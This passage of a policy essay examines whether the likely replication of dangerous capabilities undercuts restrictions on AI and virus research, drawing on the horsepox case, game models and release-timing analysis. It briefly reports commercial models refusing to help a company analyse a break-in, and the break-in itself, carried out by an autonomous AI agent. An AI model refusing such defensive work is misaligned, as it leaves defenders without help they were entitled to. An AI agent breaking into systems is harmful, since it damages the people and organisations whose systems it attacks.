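# Does the Inevitability of Replication Undermine Restrictions on Dangerous AI Capabilities?

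## The argument and what it has to show

The replication argument is the claim that restricting a dangerous capability is pointless because someone else will produce it anyway. Biologists have used it to defend experiments on viruses, and AI companies and governments use it against proposals to slow AI development or withhold AI systems. Replication here means another actor reaching the same capability by independent work, copying, theft or imitation. A restriction is any limit on doing, funding, publishing or giving access to the dangerous work.

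In an example from biology, researchers at the University of Alberta published an account in January 2018 of how they had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus (variola) that does not infect people, from synthetic DNA. The same methods could be used to build variola, which officially exists in only two repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Critics said the paper amounted to instructions. Two of the researchers replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) that talented scientists "do not need a blueprint" to extract what earlier papers already contained. They added, "Realistically all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over centuries." They advised regulating the products of the technology, above all the possession of dangerous viruses, and educating people about the risks.

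Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a more careful version of the argument for AI. Its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks used to commit it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the company reasons, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is an argument against pausing alone, and Anthropic still promises some protections regardless of what others do. It also promises to delay its most capable systems if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

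### The premises

Spelled out in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Others will reach the capability.
2. They will reach it soon.
3. Restricting it here will not slow them.
4. If the restriction does buy some delay, the delay has no use.
5. The restriction has costs, which may include handing the lead to worse actors.

Most people who use the argument say only that others will develop the same capabilities, and leave out the premises on which the conclusion mostly depends. A restriction that slows nobody creates no delay to argue about, but if it slows others even a little, the argument depends on the delay being useless or doing more harm than good. Unless the restriction does some harm, the argument is weak even if everything else in it is true, since a futile but harmless restriction would be worth keeping in case the forecast of replication was wrong.

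Delaying a dangerous capability can be useful even if others will eventually replicate it. Suppose a hostile group will gain a capability immediately if a laboratory publishes its method, or in three years if the laboratory keeps the method private. Suppose also that a defence takes two years to build. The group gets the capability either way, but publication gives it two years to attack before the defence is ready, while secrecy allows the defence to be ready a year before the group can attack. This assumes that somebody knows what defence to build and starts immediately; if nobody does, the delay only postpones the harm.

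Postponement alone may have some value, though people disagree about how much. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing, that for all the effort "you'll probably just die a few years later". Someone who raises this objection accepts that slowing is possible but questions what the extra years are worth. Evidence that rivals are catching up can't settle how much those years are worth.

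The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts nearly all of the case for inevitability but rejects the conclusion that delay is pointless. Toner argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but denying everyone a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, gets harder every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion. Permanent denial would then be both invasive and ineffective.

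That leaves the interval before the capability becomes widely available, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. During it, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and helping operators of power grids and water systems repair their software. Modest restrictions lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and better forecasting of dangerous capabilities lengthens it by giving governments earlier warning. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too hard. This is a real weakness, because the value of delay then depends on institutions that may not act.

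### What would count as evidence

The premise that others will reach a capability is more plausible if other groups have the skill, the materials and a reason to try. Several groups already working in parallel would be stronger evidence. Experts disagreed about how much the horsepox synthesis added to existing methods. Noyce and Evans pointed to the reconstruction of poliovirus in 2002 and to published methods for handling other large viruses. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018), the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, cited a synthetic biologist on the World Health Organization's smallpox committee who found steps in the horsepox paper that were new to the field, but he acknowledged that other virologists saw no major advance. Koblentz recounts in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that Tonix Pharmaceuticals later announced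 it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. But Tonix had also paid for the horsepox work, so its success is little evidence of what an unconnected group would have achieved.

The premise that others will get there soon depends on the lag between a capability first appearing and a comparable one appearing elsewhere. Toner writes that it often takes "only a couple of years" for a task that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a good gaming chip. A software team can do much more in that time than a government can, so the lag has to be compared with the time a particular defence needs. It also has to be measured for the dangerous capability itself, because a rival may match a model's general test scores but still be behind on that capability, or have the capability despite lower general scores.

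Whether a restriction slows anyone is harder to observe, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. People often conclude that a restriction did not slow developers because it did not stop them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that American limits on selling advanced chips to China do seem to have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies, but did not prevent the Chinese developer DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models. These findings are compatible. DeepSeek might have gone further with more chips, or the shortage might have pushed it to find efficiencies sooner, and we cannot tell which from the release of a good model.

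The replication argument also depends on how rivals acquire a capability. Restricting the first laboratory will hardly delay a rival who develops the capability independently, but it could delay one who copies a published method, steals a model or imitates its outputs, because that rival needs an original to work from. Evidence of fast copying therefore supports the argument by showing that capabilities spread once they exist, but also undermines it by suggesting that holding back the original would have slowed the copy.

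The relevant evidence for the claim that delay has no use is what defenders did with the time they had. There can be much to do, as with smallpox. Inglesby notes that virtually nobody today has immunity to it and that vaccine reserves are limited and concentrated in a few countries. Several more years before synthesis became easy would be worth having if governments used them to build up vaccine reserves, but the sceptic would have a point if governments left the reserves as they were.

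Restriction can do harm in two ways. First, it can prevent whatever good the work would have done. Noyce and Evans hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine and, further off, for viruses engineered to attack cancers. For the vaccine, at least, little seems to depend on the synthesis, since Inglesby reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox strain, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary. Second, restriction can displace the work to other people, places or funders, possibly less careful ones. The horsepox experiment may be an example, since a private company paid for it and a Canadian laboratory did it. In Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, said that a proposal in the United States would have gone through more approvals and that he did not know whether it would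 have passed. But Evans already worked in Alberta, so the location alone does not show that the work moved because of American rules.

In AI, the fear of displacement is mostly a fear of China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump refused. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Anthropic objected to pausing alone, so a pause by everyone would resolve its objection, but Trump's would remain unless China paused too and he believed it. A commentary in Just Security raises a narrower worry, that shutting down American work on freely downloadable models would probably not slow Chinese developers and would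 push the world's users towards Chinese models.

These claims about who would lead need more detail than they usually get. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination. A restriction that shortens a two-year lead by three months is very different from one that puts the other country ahead. The argument from worse actors also needs a reason to think the other side would be worse for the risk in question. A rival government may be a greater military threat but still be as anxious as anyone else to keep amateurs from making smallpox.

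### What can be restricted

"Restriction" covers limits on an experiment, its funding, its publication, and access to the result or the means of producing it. The replication argument does not apply equally to all four, and the horsepox case involved each of them. The university approved the experiment. Tonix funded it, so a government could not have controlled the work through its own grants. Several people wrote to the publisher to oppose publication, but the publisher consulted an internal committee and went ahead. As for access, companies that sell DNA screen orders for resemblance to regulated pathogens, and the World Health Organization recommends that nobody outside the two authorised sites hold more than a fifth of the variola genome.

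Inglesby concedes something close to a replication argument about publication. Journals have their own reviewers and criteria, so even if many refuse a paper, it needs only one to accept it. Inglesby concludes that oversight should come earlier, before an experiment is funded or started, and that refusal to publish should be kept for dangers the earlier review missed. So an observation that defeats one restriction can be a reason to prefer another. Restricting the work itself also holds back proof that the result is possible, which keeping the method secret cannot do once the result is known.

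For AI, doing the work means training a model, and funding it means paying for chips, electricity and staff. Publishing it can mean releasing a research paper or the model itself. When a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight release of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) notes that leading American developers, by contrast, keep their weights private.

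A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse some requests, admit only some customers (as Anthropic did when it released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026) or withdraw the model entirely. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such withdrawal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, which no developer could do with published weights.

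### Who the someone else is

The "someone" in "someone else will do it" could be a state, an organised group or a lone amateur, and their resources differ greatly. States have laboratories, money and time, and it is safe to assume that a determined state will develop many dangerous capabilities. Organised groups, such as a well-funded terrorist organisation, have some of those resources. A lone amateur has almost none. Noyce and Evans wrote that assembling a poxvirus takes "advanced scientific training, insider knowledge, and infrastructure that is not widely accessible". The talented scientists they describe, who need no blueprint, are therefore few, and an expert's ability to repeat the work is poor evidence that a novice could.

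Anthropic makes similar distinctions in its policy. One threshold covers models that might help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that might give a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars a substitute for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new ones. For AI that can automate research, the company recommends protection even against teams backed by leading states. A safeguard that is useless against a state's intelligence service may still keep a capability from most of the people who would use it for murder.

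Rival developers matter because they decide how widely the capability spreads next, though they are seldom the attackers themselves. If a rival matches a dangerous model and keeps it hosted behind good safeguards, the amateur still has to wait, but if the rival publishes the weights, the amateur can have the model the same day. Restrictions can also delay defenders. A restriction that keeps vaccine researchers or security engineers from the capability for as long as it keeps attackers from it may waste the extra time. A defender-first window is meant to avoid this by giving selected defenders the capability before it is generally available.

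### Why biology is the usual precedent

Biologists and governments have argued about this problem for more than two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes the official definition of dual-use biological research, which is legitimate scientific work that someone may misuse to threaten public health or national security. The narrower term, dual-use research of concern, covers legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Reviewers try to pick out this narrower category because most of biology could serve a bad purpose somehow.

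In 2004, the United States chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to consider these questions. The board has up to 25 voting members, from microbiology, law enforcement, publishing and other fields. Under the charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, it provides "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" to federal departments, but it cannot block an experiment or a paper. Its best-known advice concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012. Its remit has since moved towards AI. Under a later charge, it is to advise on how to manage computational models that could help design pathogens, including by controlling access to them.

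The precedent is imperfect. The largest difference is that a person who has read the horsepox paper still needs the DNA, and variola DNA is not available by mail order. They also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written methods. Noyce and Evans mention unstable DNA constructs, inefficient reactions and methods sections that leave out what experts already know. These barriers are weakening (the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years, by their figures), but each new group still has to overcome them. By contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the working capability, and each further copy costs little and works as well as the original.

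That makes the replication argument stronger for AI after release, but in some respects weaker before it, because training a frontier model takes a cluster that is far easier to find than a small virus laboratory. Toner estimates that such a cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The two fields overlap when an AI model is dangerous because it helps people make a virus. Copying the model spreads the advice at once, but the DNA, equipment and laboratory skill remain as hard to get as before.

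## Theory of delay when others will follow

The excuse that someone else will do it is much older than the dispute over AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in an authorised Polish translation, Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. The essay opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that the country would do better to drop the research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do the work if he refuses. Glover observes that few people would accept this excuse from a hired killer or a police torturer, though it may be just as true in their case. He also thinks that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

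### Whether one refusal matters

Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a small one. Suppose a hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they come back, and each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the village goes just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, everyone who contributes is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could notice that share. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

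The principle applies when a restriction would slow others only slightly. If fifty laboratories each publish a paper that brings a dangerous capability forward by a week, and the effects add up, the capability arrives almost a year early. Each laboratory is responsible for the week it contributed, even if it argues that a week hardly matters.

It is harder to answer someone whose act changes nothing. Glover thinks the common reply, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, fails. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to describe the act fully. If every biologist accepted weapons work whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, nothing would change. If the description leaves out other people's behaviour, following the test can be disastrous. One state in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if they all did,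 and then be destroyed. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone has the same form as this objection to disarming alone.

Glover finds the side effects of refusing a more promising reason to refuse. The scientist who refuses may find something more useful to do, while the person who takes the job instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle may make the work a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts the job in order to do it badly has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can keep that habit out of the rest of their life. But the benefits of refusing aren't guaranteed. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody and lose a great deal by refusing. In such a case Glover thinks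 we should accept the argument. He rejects the alternative of refusing to take part in wrongdoing whatever the result, since other people usually suffer for it.

Some of the replies dispute the ethics. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, points out that someone who cares about fairness thinks it wrong to leave a shared task to others, even if this makes nobody's work harder. A laboratory that publishes while its rivals hold back could be unfair in this way. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Derek Parfit held in 1984 that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong, partly because we should count the effects of what we do together. Parfit withdrew that reason in a 1988 rough draft, *What We Together Do*, writing that "the mistake was mine".

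In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen gives a more practical reply, questioning how anyone could know that an act makes no difference. Some governments defend arms sales to oppressive regimes by pointing to other sellers. In 2014, after police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on protesters, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said, "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen replies that a government would need to know not only that other sellers exist, but also how much the buyer wants and when, how much the others can supply, whether they might refuse a licence, and what they charge. An extra seller can push prices down, so that the regime buys more weapons or has money left for something else. Christensen adds that a sale can insult the regime's victims, who reasonably take it as a sign that the seller does not care about them. If another country had made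 the sale, this seller would not have insulted them.

Christensen also distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference from those who would sell regardless. This distinction is useful for AI too. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable systems when no competitor is close behind, so it can use the replication argument only when one is. A company that would go ahead regardless is not really relying on the argument. As with arms, a company that does rely on it needs to know not only that competitors exist but also when they will have the dangerous capability, whether they will release it, and whether its own work is helping them.

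### How the prediction can come true by itself

Glover describes a kind of side effect he calls a spiral, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. In a run on a currency, falling demand makes people trust the currency less, so demand falls further. Often no one can predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Forecasts that everybody will build a dangerous technology can also feed a spiral, if each actor builds because it expects the others to.

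Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to build something dangerous. In this invented example, each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A laboratory that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from building, so it does better to hold back only if p is above two thirds. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to hold back, both build. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to hold back, both do. In either case, the laboratories' expectations help produce the outcome that seems to confirm them.

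Reassurance works only if each laboratory likes joint restraint best. If building alone were worth 5, each would build regardless of what it expected the other to do, and reassurance would be useless without some penalty for building. The company leaders who supported a coordinated slowdown in 2026 seem to have had preferences like those in the original example. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins is closer to the second case. In either case, if each actor bases its forecast on the others' forecasts, their agreement does not count as several independent pieces of evidence.

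*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts a case in which such a forecast was partly right. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, which could make an enormous explosion possible. He assumed that other scientists were running similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He was right that others would make the discovery but overestimated how close they were to a weapon. The episode is not evidence of a full spiral, because it does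 not show that the British project drove the German one.

A leader can also speed up its followers by succeeding, even if it keeps its method secret. Suppose a follower has four plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes a year to test. Testing them one at a time takes two and a half years on average. If the leader's success reveals which approach works, the follower needs only one year. Even if it reveals only that some approach works, a sponsor who had put the chance of success at 20% and refused to fund the follower may now agree to.

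The hydrogen bomb may be an example. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together its mechanism in the late 1970s and published it, although the four governments thought to know the secret had all kept it. The staff already knew that a working mechanism existed. They did not have to build a bomb, however, so the case is better evidence about keeping secrets than about building weapons.

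The second premise of the replication argument, that others will soon develop the same capability, therefore depends partly on what the leader does. A developer that is already behind can treat its rivals' progress as given, but a leader that cites its followers' speed as a reason to press on may be causing that speed through its own work.

### The unilateralist's curse

Groups can make harmful decisions even without rivalry. Bostrom and colleagues imagine several groups, each able to do something that would affect everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, and each goes ahead only if it judges that the benefits outweigh the harm. Each judgement contains some random error. Because any one group can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement, which is likely to be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the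 unilateralist's curse and compare it with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

If five groups decide independently and each has a 10% chance of releasing, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. That chance rises to 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each group's chance of releasing and N is the number of groups.

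Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how bad the release would be. In their model, each group estimates the release's true value with an error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, so that the release is harmful by about the size of a typical error, each group has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 50% with four groups and 58% with five. The curse is weaker if the groups make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one flawed analysis, so that either all or none would release, a 10% chance for each would remain a 10% chance overall.

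These numbers support the premise that someone else will do it, but they do not show that one group's restraint is pointless. If a group that had decided to release changes its mind, the probability of release falls from 100% to 34%, the chance that at least one of the other four groups releases. With nineteen other groups, it would fall only to 86%. "Someone else will do it" is a reasonable summary of 86% but a poor one of 34%, so it matters how many other groups there really are and how likely each is to act.

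The unilateralist's curse gives a group that thinks release is beneficial a reason to doubt its judgment, particularly if others could have gone ahead and chose not to. It gives no reason to release to a group that thinks release is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious a group that favors release should be if it cannot talk to the others. On their assumptions about how good or bad such projects usually are, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever its estimate of the project's value is above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four groups at least 1.

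"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share evidence, adjust their own estimates, or let the group decide. Letting the group decide can be very effective. If each of the five groups has a 10% chance of favouring a harmful release, and all accept a majority vote, the chance of release falls from 41% to under 1%. Letting one arbitrarily chosen group decide would reduce it to 10%. Such rules can also block beneficial releases. If a release is beneficial and each group has a 60% chance of recognising this, at least one will almost certainly go ahead when each acts alone, but a majority will approve only 68% of the time.

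So the curse supports collective rules over giving up, if the groups can make rules and keep to them. National law may not be enough, because the most optimistic country can still allow what the others forbid. A country may also join the vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the project dangerous and never developed the ability, which biases the vote towards going ahead. The curse can also work against restriction. If an agreement needs five signatures and each country has a 10% chance of refusing, it fails 41% of the time.

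The most obvious objection is that the world has benefited a lot from people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, about the American war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some recklessness did them good. They suspect that science today, which rewards people for being first, no longer has enough deference to offset recklessness.

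Another limit, which matters more for AI, is that Bostrom and colleagues assume an action is equally good or bad whoever takes it. Anthropic's version of the replication argument rests on the opposite assumption, that a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one. The unilateralist's curse therefore cannot settle whether it is better for a careful developer to displace a careless one.

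### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction can delay defenders as well as attackers, so its value depends on which of them it delays more. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyses this mathematically for a laboratory that already has a dangerous AI model and must decide how to release it. In this analysis, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model, and so can many scattered defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly depend on what is easy to get.

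Commey assumes that each of the first two groups waits a random time for an adequate substitute, with the same chance of finding one in every week of waiting. Each group then has a single rate, λ, and an average wait of 1/λ, so a group with a rate of 2 per year waits six months on average. The rate combines several routes, including independent development, theft, copying a hosted model by training on its outputs, buying access through a middleman, and using a rival's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add. An adversary with a rate of 1 per year from theft and 1 per year from independent development waits six months on average, and security that stopped theft entirely would double that to a year.

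Commey compares the groups by adding up the time each has access, discounting later years at a rate ρ. Under restriction, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years of access. This rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the discount rate is 0.35, and adversaries wait 1.05 years on average while defenders wait 1.43. Immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, adversaries lose about 0.77 of those years and defenders lose about 0.95.

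Defenders sometimes lose out in this way. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider could lift them. Hugging Face also had a substitute, which a small hospital might not.

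Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, the laboratory should not necessarily release the model. In the baseline, restriction still delays the adversaries, though it delays the defenders more. After one year of restriction, 61% of the sophisticated adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have found a substitute, so release would help the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no substitutes, in which case they would gain the most from release. If they had no other route, release would help all of them.

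The capability may also be more useful to one side. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to adversaries, so release adds slightly more to adversaries than to defenders after a year. Whether release is better overall depends on these quantities, on how much harm or protection each group produces with the capability, and on lasting losses, since nobody can recall a released model.

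In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that control is better than release unless adversaries find substitutes faster than a certain speed. This threshold does not always exist. If opportunistic misuse is severe or the permanent losses are large, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Control no longer denies anything to an adversary that already has a substitute, but it may still keep the capability from everyone else who would misuse it.

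### Whether defenders can finish first

A defender-first window helps only if the chosen defenders get some protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes with a public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

P is the probability that a typical defender finishes in time. The defenders' speed is μ, so 1/μ is the average time they take to turn access into working protection. The adversaries' speed in finding a substitute is λ, the window lasts τ, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

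Suppose adversaries need six months on average and the window is also six months, so λ is 2 per year and τ is 0.5 years. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4 per year and P is 4/6 × (1 − e^(−3)), or 0.63. If they need twelve months, μ is 1 per year and P is 1/3 × (1 − e^(−1.5)), or 0.26. The table applies the same formula to longer windows, with adversaries still needing six months on average.

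| Defenders' average time | Six-month window | Twelve-month window | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 months | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Slow defenders gain little from a longer window, because the adversaries are likely to find a substitute before the defenders finish. Doubling the window raises the defenders' chance of finishing in time from 0.26 to 0.32, but halving the time they need raises it to 0.43. If the adversaries need twelve months instead of six to find a substitute, the chance also rises to 0.32, and a longer window becomes more valuable. A laboratory that wants to help defenders therefore has reason to spend money on helping them install protection and on preventing theft, as well as debating release dates.

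These results depend heavily on the assumption that each party's chance of success stays the same from week to week. Under it, adversaries who average six months have a 15% chance of succeeding in the first month. If adversaries always took exactly six months, defenders would always finish in time if they took exactly three months and never if they took exactly twelve. Real projects probably fall somewhere between constant chances and fixed completion times. The formula also describes a single typical defender, so a probability of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of hospitals are safe. Most may not have received the model at all. Commey leaves out patches that fail and defenders who leak the model. The patching figures from the 2026 release of Claude Mythos give some idea of how long deployment takes in practice.

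### What the model assumes

Commey assumes that the laboratory can commit to a release plan and that the groups find substitutes independently. However, a foreign company might publish a model that gives every group a substitute on the same day. The model also omits how a leader's success encourages followers. Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a real one might be good at finding software flaws and bad at exploiting them. The baseline assumes that everyone can use an open-weight model as soon as it comes out, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3 model, which most small defenders do not have. Above all, Commey has to assume how bad a catastrophe would be, so the model cannot be used to estimate it.

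Commey uses the full model to compare four policies: keeping control of the AI model, a defender-first window followed by release, releasing the weights with safeguards that users can remove, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. With the baseline figures, a window of 1.72 years does best, and release with safeguards is a close second. Commey warns against treating this result as a recommendation, partly because the best window is close to the full model's two-year maximum.

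The ranking changes with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, control in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Control ranked first in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower set of values and in 32.3% with a wider set, where it did so almost as often as release with safeguards.

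Control won in 25.3% of the combinations where adversaries were in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9% of those where they were in the fastest. It won in only 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter, but 38.2% of those where it was in the highest. The choice therefore depended more on how much harm amateurs would do than on how quickly sophisticated rivals could catch up, which is what the replication argument is usually about. The benefits of open release mattered about as much as either. Commey did not estimate any of these inputs from data, and says that nobody has yet measured how long particular adversaries and defenders need. Studies of how fast AI models catch up with one another are related, but they measure when a rival releases a model rather than when a criminal group can use the capability.

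### Adaptation and irreversible release

Toner's adaptation buffer and Commey's window both depend on how quickly defences develop compared with how quickly the capability spreads, but Toner counts more things as defence. Many of the preparations Toner lists need no access to the dangerous model, so a government can start as soon as it knows what is coming. Toner argues that the buffer had already begun by early 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that models were close to having this ability.

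Toner criticizes a strategy proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and building in safeguards against misuse. Toner objects only to relying on these measures to stop the spread permanently, not to using some of them to buy time. Toner is equally critical of open-source advocates who show that permanent denial would fail but don't address the danger that remains. In Toner's experience, many people who call for nonproliferation say when pressed that they want a delay of a year or two, which is much the same as wanting a buffer.

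One objection is that no buffer is needed if defenders always have better models than attackers. Toner thinks better models will help defenders in some cases but should be only part of the preparation. A better model can find a flaw in a water company's software, but someone still has to install the fix. A buffer can end without warning if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much more dangerous.

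In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the more basic question of whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Some obstacles are reversible, such as a state's refusal to let inspectors in, but Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so after a release a government would have to watch every small cluster in the world.

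Barnett thinks it may be too late to restrict such a model once it has been trained, because nobody knows how to prove that they have deleted one. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had. If Barnett is right, an agreement that lets everyone build the model and then restricts its use will be much harder to keep than an agreement not to build it.

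Barnett agrees with Toner that a given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take ten after about six years. At the fastest rate, this would happen in less than two years. Toner concludes that society should adapt, while Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict research that makes training cheaper. Restricting research is much more intrusive than monitoring data centres, and Barnett acknowledges that it would be hard to enforce and verify.

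Toner and Barnett disagree less than it first appears because they have different dangers in mind. Toner discusses people misusing AI and explicitly excludes AI systems escaping human control, a danger to which Toner is much less confident society could adapt. Barnett includes that danger, along with models that could help build more dangerous successors. Preparing for a release is a reasonable plan if the worst result is a wave of hacking that better software can eventually stop. But if nobody would recover from the worst result, a few years of preparation may not be enough, and the ability to say no later is more valuable.

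The value of delaying a release depends on what others do in the meantime. Suppose a release is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the world, and a year's delay loses 2 either way but reveals which it is. Releasing now is worth 0 on average. Waiting and releasing only if the news is good is worth 5 − 2, or 3. But if a rival is certain to release the same thing within the year, the world gets the average result anyway, and waiting is worth −2. With these invented figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a rival's release is below 60%. Because a release is permanent, there is a strong reason to wait if few others can make it, and to seek an agreement if many can.

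Barnett does not claim to know when the opportunity to restrain AI will disappear. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or know before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with measures that would not themselves stop anything: tracking AI chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, developing ways to check what the chips are running, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and opening talks between the United States and China. These measures would be far less burdensome than a halt. They would also give each government better evidence of what the others are building, which people who make the replication argument usually have to guess.

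## How biosecurity boards decided what could be published

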